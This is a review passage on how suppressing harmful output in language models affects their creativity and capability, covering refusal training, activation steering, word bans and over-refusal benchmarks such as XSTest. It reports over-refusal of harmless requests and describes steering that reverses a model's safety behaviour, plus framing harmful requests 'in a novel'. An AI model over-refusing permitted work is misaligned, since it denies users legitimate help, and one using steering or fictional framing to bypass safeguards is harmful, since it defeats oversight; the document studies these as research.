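# Effects of suppressing harmful output on the creativity and capability of language models

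## How harmful output is suppressed and how side effects are measured

Large language models learn from text that includes threats, slurs and instructions for violence, and without further work they will produce similar text on request. Developers therefore suppress such output. Suppression here means any method that makes a model less likely to produce a given kind of text. These methods can also affect text that developers did not mean to suppress. Suppose a novelist asks for a murderer's monologue from a model trained to refuse violent requests. The model may refuse, or it may comply but give the murderer sudden remorse and a paragraph on the value of life. It may write a good monologue but give nearly the same one to every other novelist who asks. The training may also have left the model's fiction unharmed.

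In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave a model from the French company Mistral a safety instruction and asked it how best to blow up a fake hospital in a film. The model replied that this was "not ethical or appropriate".

### From base model to aligned model

A language model starts as a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It does not yet follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a small base model that continues an instruction as if it were a passage of text. An aligned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions, suit human preferences and avoid harm.

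*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and later recipes follow the same outline. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote many of these answers, and the SFT set covered about 13,000 prompts. The second stage is preference training. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

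The preferences need not come from people or concern harm. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that takes its rewards from an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. The developers of Olmo 2, an open model family, had GPT-4o choose between answers, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the four qualities GPT-4o scored: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following.

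Developers suppress harmful output mainly through refusal training, which is further training on examples in which the model declines harmful requests. The data can be very simple. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used 80 harmful requests, matched in rotation with eight short refusals, plus 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that without added harmless tasks, its safety data would pair short requests almost only with refusals, so a model could do well by refusing anything short. Developers can also teach refusals at the preference stage, where the same project used pairs of answers that ranked a refusal above an unsafe reply.

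Some aligned models are also reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) scored the chain and the answer separately, because a model can give harmful help in the chain and then refuse in the answer.

### Where suppression can act

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers used to process every request. Developers can also filter the data before training. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Ngo and others removed documents likely to prompt a language model to produce any of a set of trigger phrases. Models trained on the remaining data generated less harmful text but were slightly worse at modelling language in general.

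The simplest way to suppress harmful output after training is through the prompt. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) came with a standing instruction, reproduced in *TuCo* (2025), that answers "should not include any harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". A prompt can also include examples. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues placed fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before each request. None of the conversations showed a refusal, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour.

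A developer can also intervene in the choice of the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software around it can rule some of them out. Word blocking works this way and ignores context, so a ban on "knife" removes the word from both a threat and a novelist's monologue.

As a language model runs, it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each token. Activation steering shifts these activations along a chosen direction without changing the model's weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) compares its own method with two that add or remove a "refusal" direction. Some researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept.

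Finally, a separate filter, often a second language model called a guard model, can check the request or the finished answer and block it. The filter may block the monologue, but it cannot make the writing blander because it does not change the model that writes.

### What the studies measure

Capability usually means accuracy on tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. Some studies use a more basic measure. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) counted how often a steered model still gave the highest probability to the correct next token.

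Creativity is harder to measure, so many studies instead measure output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another. They typically sample a batch of answers, often sixteen, convert each into a vector that represents its meaning, and average the distances between all pairs of vectors.

Average pairwise distance and the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct outputs a set contains, measure variety but not quality. Suppose a model writes ten stories from the prompt "a lighthouse keeper receives a letter". In five of them the letter comes from a drowned brother, in the other five it comes from a bank, and the stories within each group are near-copies. Ten stories make 45 pairs, and 25 of those pairs cross the two groups. If near-copies have a distance of 0 and unrelated stories a distance of 1, the average distance is 25/45, or about 0.56,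 and the Vendi score is 2. Ten pages of unrelated gibberish would raise the average distance to about 1 and the Vendi score to about 10, though no reader would call them creative. Ten near-copies of one brilliant story would have an average distance of about 0 and a Vendi score of about 1.

Originality depends instead on how far a story departs from what people and models have already written, so it can't be judged from the ten stories alone. The drowned brother, for example, may be a stock plot. Quality, meaning how good readers find a story, is also a separate property, since readers may rate a conventional story above an original one.

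Diversity has several parts, including variety in wording and variety in meaning. A model that retells one plot in ten different vocabularies varies only the wording. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found roughly this pattern as Olmo 3 went through alignment. On tasks with checkable answers, they also measured diversity among the correct answers alone. Without that step, a model that stops making varied mistakes would appear to have lost diversity.

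Assessing originality and quality requires human readers, who are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. A judge's reliability depends on what it is assessing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with expert annotators on 1,920 answers. They agreed 98.4% of the time on safety but only 63.2% on conciseness, which is a much simpler quality than literary merit.

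### Over-refusal and XSTest

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues built to detect over-refusal, contains 250 harmless questions in ten groups of 25. Each question contains alarming words or touches a sensitive subject, but a human reader can easily see that it is harmless. One group uses words with a second, violent meaning ("kill a Python process"). Others use figures of speech, ask for definitions or historical facts, or place violence in a safe setting such as a video game. The suite also includes 200 unsafe questions that change the harmless ones as little as possible ("kill a person"), because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

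The researchers sorted the answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A partial refusal might say that killing time is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time at an airport. Automatically searching for stock phrases was less reliable. It wrongly classed one of GPT-4's answers as a refusal because the answer began with an apology about the user's dead hamster.

| Model (2023) | Harmless questions: full / partial refusal | Unsafe questions: full / partial refusal |
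|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original safety prompt | 38% / 21.6% | 99.5% / 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no prompt | 14% / 15.6% | 97.5% / 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no prompt | 0.8% / 0.8% | 23.5% / 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% / 9.2% | 87.5% / 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% / 2% | 97.5% / 2% |

These models are long out of date, but their errors are instructive. Llama 2 with its original prompt did worst on violence in safe settings, the group nearest to the novelist's request. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions and partially refused the last. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model had learned to react to words like "killing" rather than to the meaning of the sentence. They could not check this against Llama 2's training data, which Meta had not published. *Refuse without Refusal* later gave the idea some experimental support by showing that training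 on the reasons for a refusal, without the stock refusal sentence, reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

XSTest's designers acknowledge that its questions are single English sentences and that a good score does not prove that a model handles longer requests well. They also point out that some over-refusal may be worth accepting. People who want harmful instructions can ask for them "in a novel", so a developer who blocks such requests will also turn away some real novelists.

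### The origin of "alignment tax"

The term "alignment tax" originally meant the extra time, lost performance or other disadvantage of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page still defines it this broadly, and the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on added development time. Askell and colleagues asked in 2021 whether aligned language models would be weaker than raw ones. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the term for losses they had observed. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT fell behind GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. Mixing in further training on the original kind of text removed much of the loss, and the contractors liked the answers just as well.

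In its narrower sense, the alignment tax is the ability a model loses when developers align it, whether or not that involves teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested showed no refusals, and InstructGPT's training rewarded whatever the contractors preferred. Researchers call a loss a "safety tax" when they trace it to the safety training of a reasoning model.

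### Why the cause is hard to isolate

If the novelist gets more uniform monologues from an aligned model than from its base model, refusal training is only one possible cause, because aligned models also receive a lot of other training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for Olmo 3, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. The SFT examples include 227,579 on using software tools, 186,345 on Python algorithms, and 10,957 from CoCoNot, one of the safety sets. Any of this material, or the style of the models that wrote the example answers, could make a model's fiction less varied.

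Testing a model after each training stage helps identify where a change occurs. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, Latif and colleagues found that unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the Olmo 3 base model to 3.0% after the SFT stage of its Instruct version. DPO then made the model less safe, but Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity of meaning kept falling at that stage. Tighter suppression is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lost variety. Comparing stages can't determine the rest of the explanation, because each stage changes both the data and the training objective.

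Comparisons between released models are even weaker evidence because the models differ in more than their safety training. According to *TuCo*, the developers of Llama 2 used safety data, while the developers of Mistral's model used only instruction data. The Llama 2 model in the XSTest table is also ten times the size of the Mistral one, and a different company trained it on different text.

Two designs do better. The first keeps the weights fixed and switches one thing on or off. The two Llama 2 rows in the table differ only in the prompt, so the prompt accounts for the gap between 38% and 14% full refusals. Askell and colleagues ran programming tests with and without their prompt and found that the prompt hurt small models but helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Steering and word blocking can also be tested this way, but refusal training cannot, because it can't be switched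 off once it is in the weights.

To isolate the effect of refusal training, researchers need to train two copies of the same starting model with the same recipe, leaving the refusal examples out of one copy. Ideally, they replace those examples with harmless ones so that both copies get the same amount of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) made a matched comparison, though it varied the text used late in pretraining and not the refusal data. Its two branches learned an arithmetic task equally well, with accuracies of 40.0% and 39.8%, but their refusal rates diverged, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

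Some matched studies, however, do not isolate refusal training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained three base models by several methods on the same 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety prompts. Janiak and colleagues applied four preference methods to one SFT model, using a mixture of general and safety data. Both studies provide evidence about training methods, but neither includes a version of the model trained without safety data.

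Even a well-designed study can mislead if it counts refusals in its other scores. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals on XSTest used the same short sentence. If a model gives the novelist that reply ten times, the outputs have zero diversity and any judge will rate them worthless as fiction, even if the model can still write murderers as well as before. Studies that do not score refused and answered requests separately will record this as a loss of creativity.

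## Theoretical reasons to expect side effects, and reasons to doubt them

Several researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that suppression will affect more than its target. The most exact of these arguments concerns activation steering.

### Steering: a linear gain and a quadratic loss

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) proves two bounds on the effects of adding a vector to a model's activations. The paper defines alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, and helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to a question that has one. For small vectors, alignment rises in proportion to the vector's size, while helpfulness falls with the square of its size.

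The proofs concern the model's last layer, where the model converts its activations into a score for each possible next token. They assume that steering shifts this layer in proportion to the steering's strength. On requests that concern the steered behaviour, they assume the shift raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin. On unrelated questions, they assume the shift acts as random noise, raising some answers' scores and lowering others' regardless of which answer is correct.

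On a harmful request, each extra unit of steering pushes the scores of safe and unsafe answers further apart. On an unrelated question, steering raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers others, so small changes nearly cancel. The cancellation is incomplete because the model uses an exponential function to turn scores into probabilities. Raising a score by x multiplies that answer's weight by eˣ, and lowering it by x multiplies the weight by e⁻ˣ. For small x, these two factors add up to about 2 + x², so the wrong answers gain a little weight overall, in proportion to x².

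Suppose, as an invented example, that an unsteered model answers a harmful request safely 50% of the time. On an unrelated question, it gives the correct answer 80% of the time and each of two wrong answers 10% of the time. Each unit of steering raises the safe answer's score by 0.4 relative to the unsafe answer's. On the unrelated question, the same unit raises one wrong answer's score by 0.4 and lowers the other's by 0.4.

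| Steering strength (invented example) | Safe answer | Gain, in points | Correct answer | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | 80.0% | – |
| 1 | 59.9% | 9.9 | 78.7% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 19.0 | 74.9% | 5.1 |
| 4 | 83.2% | 33.2 | 60.8% | 19.2 |
| 8 | 96.1% | 46.1 | 24.6% | 55.4 |

Doubling the strength from 1 to 2 roughly doubles the gain and quadruples the loss. By strength 8, the gain is levelling off and the loss exceeds it.

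Let r be the steering strength and B₀ the alignment of the unsteered model. The proof shows that alignment is at least tanh(Δλr/2 + artanh B₀), where Δ is the margin between aligned and misaligned answers and λ converts steering strength into movement in the last layer. (The theorem as stated omits the division by 2, which changes the scale but not the shape.) The tanh function is S-shaped, nearly straight in the middle and flat near +1. Helpfulness is at most P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)k(1 + c²r²/2)], where P₀ is the unsteered probability of the correct answer, k is a number between 0 and 1 that loosens the bound, and c is proportional to the spread of the noise.

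This second formula is only an upper limit, so helpfulness could fall faster, and the theorem alone can't guarantee that weak steering does little damage. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, came closer to a guarantee by directly calculating cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, for small steering strengths. In their simplified model, which has learned its training text perfectly, the loss is again quadratic. Perfect training puts the model at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small step in any direction raises the loss only slightly. They found the same U-shaped curve near zero in real models. However, cross-entropy penalizes any departure from the original text, including a lower probability for the harmful passages that a developer wants to suppress.

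### What the steering experiments confirmed

Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the base versions towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the aligned versions in the opposite direction. As steering strength increased, alignment in Llama 2 followed the predicted S-shape. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse each model's usual behaviour. They also asked the models multiple-choice questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science. The probability of a correct answer peaked near zero steering, fell modestly by strength 2.5 and approached 25%, the rate expected from guessing, at high strengths. The aligned Llama 2 model's programming scores also peaked near zero steering.

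These results support the shapes of the curves better than their exact values. The researchers fitted the curves with free parameters and got 0.5 to 3 for the rise in alignment, while direct measurement gave 0.1 to 0.4. The straight line for harmful requests also arose less directly than the theorem suggests. The model always chose its most probable token, so its answer to any one request flipped abruptly at some strength. The line appeared because the researchers averaged 100 requests that flipped at different strengths.

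A murderer's monologue has no correct answer, so these tests do not measure what the novelist would lose. Wolf and colleagues expect their bound to remain relevant to such tasks because it tracks how far steering moves a model from its original behaviour. But a model can move a long way and become either more or less varied. The outcome is clear only at extreme strengths, where Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the output stops depending on the prompt and a few words dominate. Models they steered very hard towards joy favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

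Refusal training may not have the same side effects as steering. Wolf and colleagues show that one step of preference training is equivalent to a small amount of steering. But training takes many small steps on several behaviours at once, and they note that it need not add the same noise. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, nevertheless found similar results for steering vectors and changes to the weights. They multiplied each change by a range of factors and measured how strongly the model still favoured coherent, relevant answers. This preference was strongest near a factor of zero and weakened as the factor grew in either direction. They attribute the decline to large changes pushing activations out of the region that the model learned to handle in training. Developers do not normally multiply a finished weight update, so the result is better evidence about excessive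 changes than about ordinary refusal training.

### Safety as a limit on novelty

*A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI* (Varshney and Varshney, 2023) makes an argument that applies to any method of suppression. It defines creativity as producing something that is both good and novel, and it measures novelty by Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new work changes the statistical distribution of earlier works. If ninety of a hundred lighthouse stories feature a letter from a drowned brother, one more such story hardly changes the distribution, while a story in which the keeper wrote the letter himself changes it more.

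One of the authors had earlier used information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to derive a limit on how far the quality and novelty of a work can rise together. On average, better work is less novel, and the limit forms a curve with all achievable works beneath it. Safety restricts which works are allowed, which shrinks the area under the curve, so the authors conclude that safe output tends towards the ordinary.

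Excluding works can't improve the curve, but it leaves the curve unchanged if the excluded works are all bad or commonplace. The argument therefore holds only if safety rules out some of the best and most novel works. The paper's definition of safety gives one reason to expect this, because it covers unexpected harms as well as expected ones. People have little experience with unfamiliar works, so a cautious developer may exclude more of them. The paper is very short and does not test whether this happens.

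Varshney and Varshney don't expect the trade-off to matter much in practice. They suggest that routine documents need only safety and poetry needs only creativity. But a public chatbot that serves novelists needs both.

### From a narrow rule to a broad self-image

Suppression might also change how a model behaves in general. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), the AI company Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. The document states that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is.

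The document's example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". Anthropic warns that if Claude learns to follow this rule even in unusual cases where the advice does not serve the person, it could generalize to being an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". That trait could then affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

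The same reasoning extends to refusals, though the constitution's example does not concern fiction. A model trained to refuse a set of violent requests could learn "do not help people commit violence" or "avoid anything for which someone might blame me". Training on those examples alone can't distinguish the two lessons, because both produce the same answers. But they lead to different answers to the novelist's request, and a model that learned the second could give the murderer his sudden remorse.

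Anthropic presents the claim as its "present understanding" and cites no data for it in that passage. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and it keeps some absolute prohibitions. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. The company now prefers to explain its reasons because it believes models need them to apply broad principles in new situations. *Refuse without Refusal* found that training on reasons reduced false refusals, which fits this view but does not show that a model's self-image had changed. The lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues proposed could produce the same false refusals even if the model had no self-image.

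Some evidence suggests that training on one value has wider effects. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measured a system-level "alignment tax" at six points as training suppressed a single value, power, in a Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization gave different trade-offs between the intended change and this tax. How far side effects spread therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the target. However, the study concerns values, and a shift in values need not make a model's stories worse.

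### Whether suppression can stay local

The main reason for doubt is that a model may represent harmful and useful material separately. This matters because, in Wolf and colleagues' formula, the loss on unrelated questions depends on the square of the noise's spread, so halving the spread cuts the loss to about a quarter when steering is weak. If the steering direction does not affect the scores of a question's answers, that source of loss disappears.

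Taimeskhanov and colleagues make a similar distinction. Steering may not affect a concept whose direction in the model is nearly at right angles to the steering vector, but it can change concepts whose representations overlap with the one being steered. Researchers can also try to separate the intended effect from the side effects. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) attributes much of the damage from steering to disrupted attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a steering vector modified to avoid this disruption kept most of the intended effect and far more of the model's performance on other tasks than ordinary steering did, so at least part of the usual loss is avoidable.

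*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a counterpart for training that restricts safety updates so that, to a first approximation, they do not change the model's loss on a set of reference text. This removes the damage that grows in proportion to the update's size. Damage that grows with the square of its size can remain, so large updates could still do substantial damage. The reference text must also cover the abilities the developer wants to keep.

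*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), however, describes earlier findings that steering works much better for some behaviours than for others, and that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning that the steering vector has the reverse of its intended effect. These findings conflict with the assumption that one shift neatly separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. Fiction is probably harder to protect than arithmetic, because a threat in a novel and a real threat can use the same words, express the same intention, and differ only in their purpose.

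### Constraints as a help to creativity

Some constraints may make writing more original. Varshney and Varshney mention in passing that people are often more creative under constraints, citing a 2012 book on creativity by R. Keith Sawyer. This is compatible with their own argument, which concerns the best an ideal system could do. Real writers rarely reach that limit. They fall back on habits, and a rule that blocks a habit can make them look for alternatives.

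The effect of a ban on variety depends on whether it removes the common choice or the uncommon ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model ends its lighthouse story with the brother's ghost 70% of the time and uses each of twenty other endings 1.5% of the time. Two of its stories will share an ending about half the time. If a developer bans the ghost and the model then uses the other endings equally often, two stories will match only 5% of the time. If the developer instead bans the twenty rare endings because they are violent, every story will end with the ghost.

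A rule's effect may also depend on its wording. A writer who is banned from using one word knows exactly what is off limits, but an instruction to avoid anything harmful leaves the boundary unclear and may lead the writer to avoid more than necessary. Even a precise ban helps only if good alternatives exist and the model can find them. *Fairness as a Creative Resource* (Rabonato and Berton, 2025) makes a related theoretical proposal that fairness could increase the aesthetic and cultural diversity of generated work.

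### What each account predicts

The predictions of these accounts differ most clearly for requests unrelated to harm. Suppose researchers train two matched copies of a model, one with refusal examples and one without, and ask both for a birthday poem. If suppression is local, readers should find no difference between the poems. If refusal training has taught the model a defensive self-image, the first copy's poem may be more cautious, even though the request contains no alarming words. Lexical overfitting would affect the murderer's monologue but not the poem.

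| Account | What experiments should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering adds noise | Accuracy on unrelated questions falls slowly at first, then about four times as much when a small strength doubles. A random vector that moves the last layer equally far does similar damage. | Accuracy stays flat at strengths that suppress harmful answers, or random vectors do far less damage. |
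| Safety shrinks the space of good, novel work | The most original work suffers most, especially in genres that need forbidden material. Routine documents change little. | At equal quality, the best suppressed outputs are as novel as the best unsuppressed ones. |
| Narrow rules teach a broad self-image | Defensive writing appears on harmless subjects far from the rule, and explaining the rule reduces it. | Changes stay within the rule's subject, whether or not developers explain it. |
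| Harmful and useful outputs are separable | A well-aimed method suppresses harm without changing accuracy, variety or quality elsewhere. | Careful targeting still causes losses on unrelated tasks. |
| Constraints help creativity | Precise bans on common choices produce work that readers find more original and no worse. | Output becomes more varied only because it becomes less coherent, or the model settles on a new cliché. |

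## Experiments with forbidden words

A ban on a particular word is the simplest form of suppression to study because the rule is exact. A short program can check how often a model obeys the ban, and researchers can run the same model without it to measure how much the ban changes the rest of the text. Most of the forbidden words in these experiments are harmless, such as "Paris" and "tapestry", so researchers learn more from them about techniques of suppression than about safety.

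### Asking a model to avoid a word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, collected 2,500 questions that each have one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". They included idioms, facts, everyday knowledge and surreal invented sentences. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer each with exactly one English word. A second version of each prompt added a sentence forbidding the natural answer by name. Rana sampled 16 answers to each question under the ban, 40,000 in all.

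How often the model broke the ban depended on how likely the word was without it. Rana calls this starting probability "semantic pressure", written P₀. When P₀ was below 0.2, 5% of answers contained the forbidden word. When P₀ was 0.8 or more, 44% did. A curve fitted to all the answers gives the expected violation rate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀))

If a model would give a word at rate P₀ without a ban, the curve predicts that it will give the word at rate 1/(1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀)) when the word is forbidden. A ban is therefore predicted to reduce a 10% rate to 6.5%, a drop of about a third, and a 90% rate to 38.6%, a drop of more than half. At P₀ = 0 the curve still predicts 5%, which suggests that a ban can introduce a word that the model would hardly ever have used. The curve describes averages well, but questions with the same P₀ differ widely.

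The one-word format makes this task harder than ordinary writing. A writer who is forbidden to use "Paris" can write "the city on the Seine", but the model had to answer in one word, and often no other word was correct. Its failure rates in prose could be quite different.

### How the suppression fails inside the model

To compare failures with successes, Rana looked at the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. This answer contained the forbidden word for 624 questions and did not for 1,876. Rana then converted the activations after each of the model's 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, into probabilities for the next token. This technique, the "logit lens", roughly shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

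Up to layer 21, the forbidden word's probability was close to zero in every case. The word emerged between layers 22 and 27, where the successes and failures also diverged. On high-pressure questions without the ban, its final probability was 0.94 in the later failures and 0.93 in the later successes. With the ban, its probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 in the successes, but kept rising to 0.86 in the failures.

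Two components of each layer have opposite effects on the forbidden word's score. Attention, which draws on earlier tokens such as the instruction, lowered the score in the last layer by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. The feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, raised it by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Rana also tested causation by running the model with the ban but replacing the activations at one layer with those from a run without the ban. Replacing late activations raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes, because it undid the suppression. Replacing activations at layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect.

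In failures, replacing late activations lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15. The ban had made the model more likely to use the word than it was with no instruction. Rana found that naming the word raised its probability in 27% of failures. In another 40%, the ban suppressed the word too weakly, and in the remaining third it changed little. Naming the word also raised its probability in 13% of successes. These increases occurred in about 170 failures and 240 successes, or roughly one question in six, so the model usually complied even when naming the word made it more probable.

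The ban does not fail because the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not", since it did so in 93% of successes as well as 90% of failures. The first version of Rana's paper did not make this comparison with successes. Rana corrected this and several programming errors, then reran every experiment. Part of the gap between failures and successes still follows from defining a failure as a case in which the word stayed probable, and all the evidence comes from one model.

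### The white bear effect

Psychologists use the term "ironic rebound" when trying not to think of something, classically a white bear, brings it to mind. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. They built 5,000 prompts from templates. A typical prompt asks for text about farm animals that doesn't mention sheep, then continues with a passage about cows and pigs. The researchers varied the length of this passage from zero to 1,024 tokens and measured the forbidden word's probability at the end.

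The forbidden word was most probable soon after the ban. Extra passages on the same subject produced the strongest rebound, and repeated text produced the weakest. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. In the other eight models, the effect had halved within the shortest quarter of the passage lengths tested.

Mann and colleagues interpret this as the instruction backfiring, but their main measure does not establish that. It compares the word's probability shortly after the ban with its probability long after the same ban. Models tend to repeat words that have just appeared, so "You may mention sheep" might produce a similar curve. Without that control, the experiment cannot separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it. Rana's comparison with a prompt without the ban is better evidence that bans can backfire, and suggests that they do so in a minority of cases.

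The two studies also found the problem in different parts of the model. Mann and colleagues switched off individual attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism, in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The heads that most increased the forbidden word's probability were in layers 12 to 17 of 32. Rana found the decisive changes near the end of Qwen and only small effects from any single layer's attention. The studies used different models, prompts and methods, so neither result shows where the problem arises in language models generally.

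### Forbidden words in a guessing game

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words, and the other players try to guess it. The game can show how a ban affects usefulness, because a description can obey the rules and still not help the guesser. For *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) copied 194 cards from an Italian edition and had two open models, the smaller of which was Gemma 3 4B, write descriptions of up to 30 words.

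The researchers enforced the rules through prompting, token blocking, and activation steering. One version of the prompt listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root. Token blocking had two versions. Blocking in advance ruled out every token that overlapped with the start of a forbidden word or a related word. Online blocking checked each word after the model completed it and went back to replace any that broke the rules. For activation steering, the researchers found an SAE feature for each forbidden word and pushed Gemma's activations away from the average direction of those features as it wrote. The steered model's prompt did not list the forbidden words.

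The researchers measured how guessable a description was by giving it to a model judge and checking whether the start of the target word was among the judge's ten most probable guesses.

| Gemma 3 4B | Obeyed all rules | Used a forbidden word verbatim | Guessable, Gemma as judge | Guessable, GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
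| Blocking in advance | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Online blocking | 96.4% | 0% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| SAE steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Any effective ban should make the target harder to guess, since the forbidden words are usually the best clues. But the prompt made the target harder to guess than either kind of blocking did, and it also produced more violations. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model following an instruction writes cautious descriptions with little information, while blocking forces it into precise paraphrases. They did not test this explanation. Blocking in advance did little extra harm even though it ruled out an average of 469 tokens per card, perhaps because Gemma has about 262,000 tokens to choose from.

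Steering appears to preserve the most information of the conditions with a ban, since Gemma could guess the subject of 21.1% of the steered descriptions. However, nearly a third of those descriptions contained a forbidden word, and another 12% contained a close relative of one. Descriptions written without a ban contained such words most often and were also the easiest to guess, which suggests that forbidden words make guessing easier.

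Candussio and colleagues do not give a separate score for the steered descriptions that followed the rules, but their percentages allow a rough check. Of the 194 steered descriptions, about 108 followed every rule, 86 broke at least one, and 41 were guessable. If more than about 27% of the rule-breaking descriptions were guessable, then fewer than 18 of the 108 compliant ones were, which is a lower rate than the 17.0% for online blocking. A rate of 27% among the rule-breaking descriptions is quite plausible, since 24.7% of descriptions were guessable with no ban. The violations therefore probably inflated the steering score, though the size of the effect can't be calculated from the published figures. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, steering did worse than both kinds of blocking even with its violations included.

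Human guessers also did best with blocking, identifying 38% of the targets, compared with 31% under steering and 23% under the prompt. The percentages imply that people saw only 29 steered descriptions and guessed nine of the targets correctly, so two more correct guesses would have brought steering level with blocking. The figures for prompting and blocking also include descriptions by GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers did not steer.

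Steering also damaged the text in ways that the guessing scores do not show. Among the descriptions given to people, 45% of the steered ones switched out of Italian, compared with 6% under blocking and none under the prompt. The switching may have improved the compliance score, because software that looks for Italian word forms would miss a forbidden word translated into English. One steered description of semolina described a hard bump on the skin. Blocking also produced a nonsensical description of semolina, which Gemma described as a drop of salty liquid.

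Blocking had a different side effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Without a chain of thought, the model gave away the target word in 3.1% of descriptions under the prompt-based ban but in 17.5% under either form of blocking. Neither the prompt nor the blocking software had a rule against this, and with the obvious clues gone, the model often used the target word itself. Letting the model reason before it answered raised its compliance with the prompt from 72.2% to 97.4%, so the success of a prompt-based ban depends partly on how much the model reasons first.

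In a separate part of the study, people wrote careful descriptions under the same rules, and other people guessed the target 85% of the time. The cards were different, but the gap between this rate and the models' is large enough to suggest that the forbidden words are not the models' main obstacle.

### Banning clichés in fiction

Language models overuse certain names and phrases, which readers call "slop". In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared 2,000 stories by Gemma 3 12B with human text and found that the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in the model's stories. They compiled lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 overused patterns and compared four ways of suppressing the patterns.

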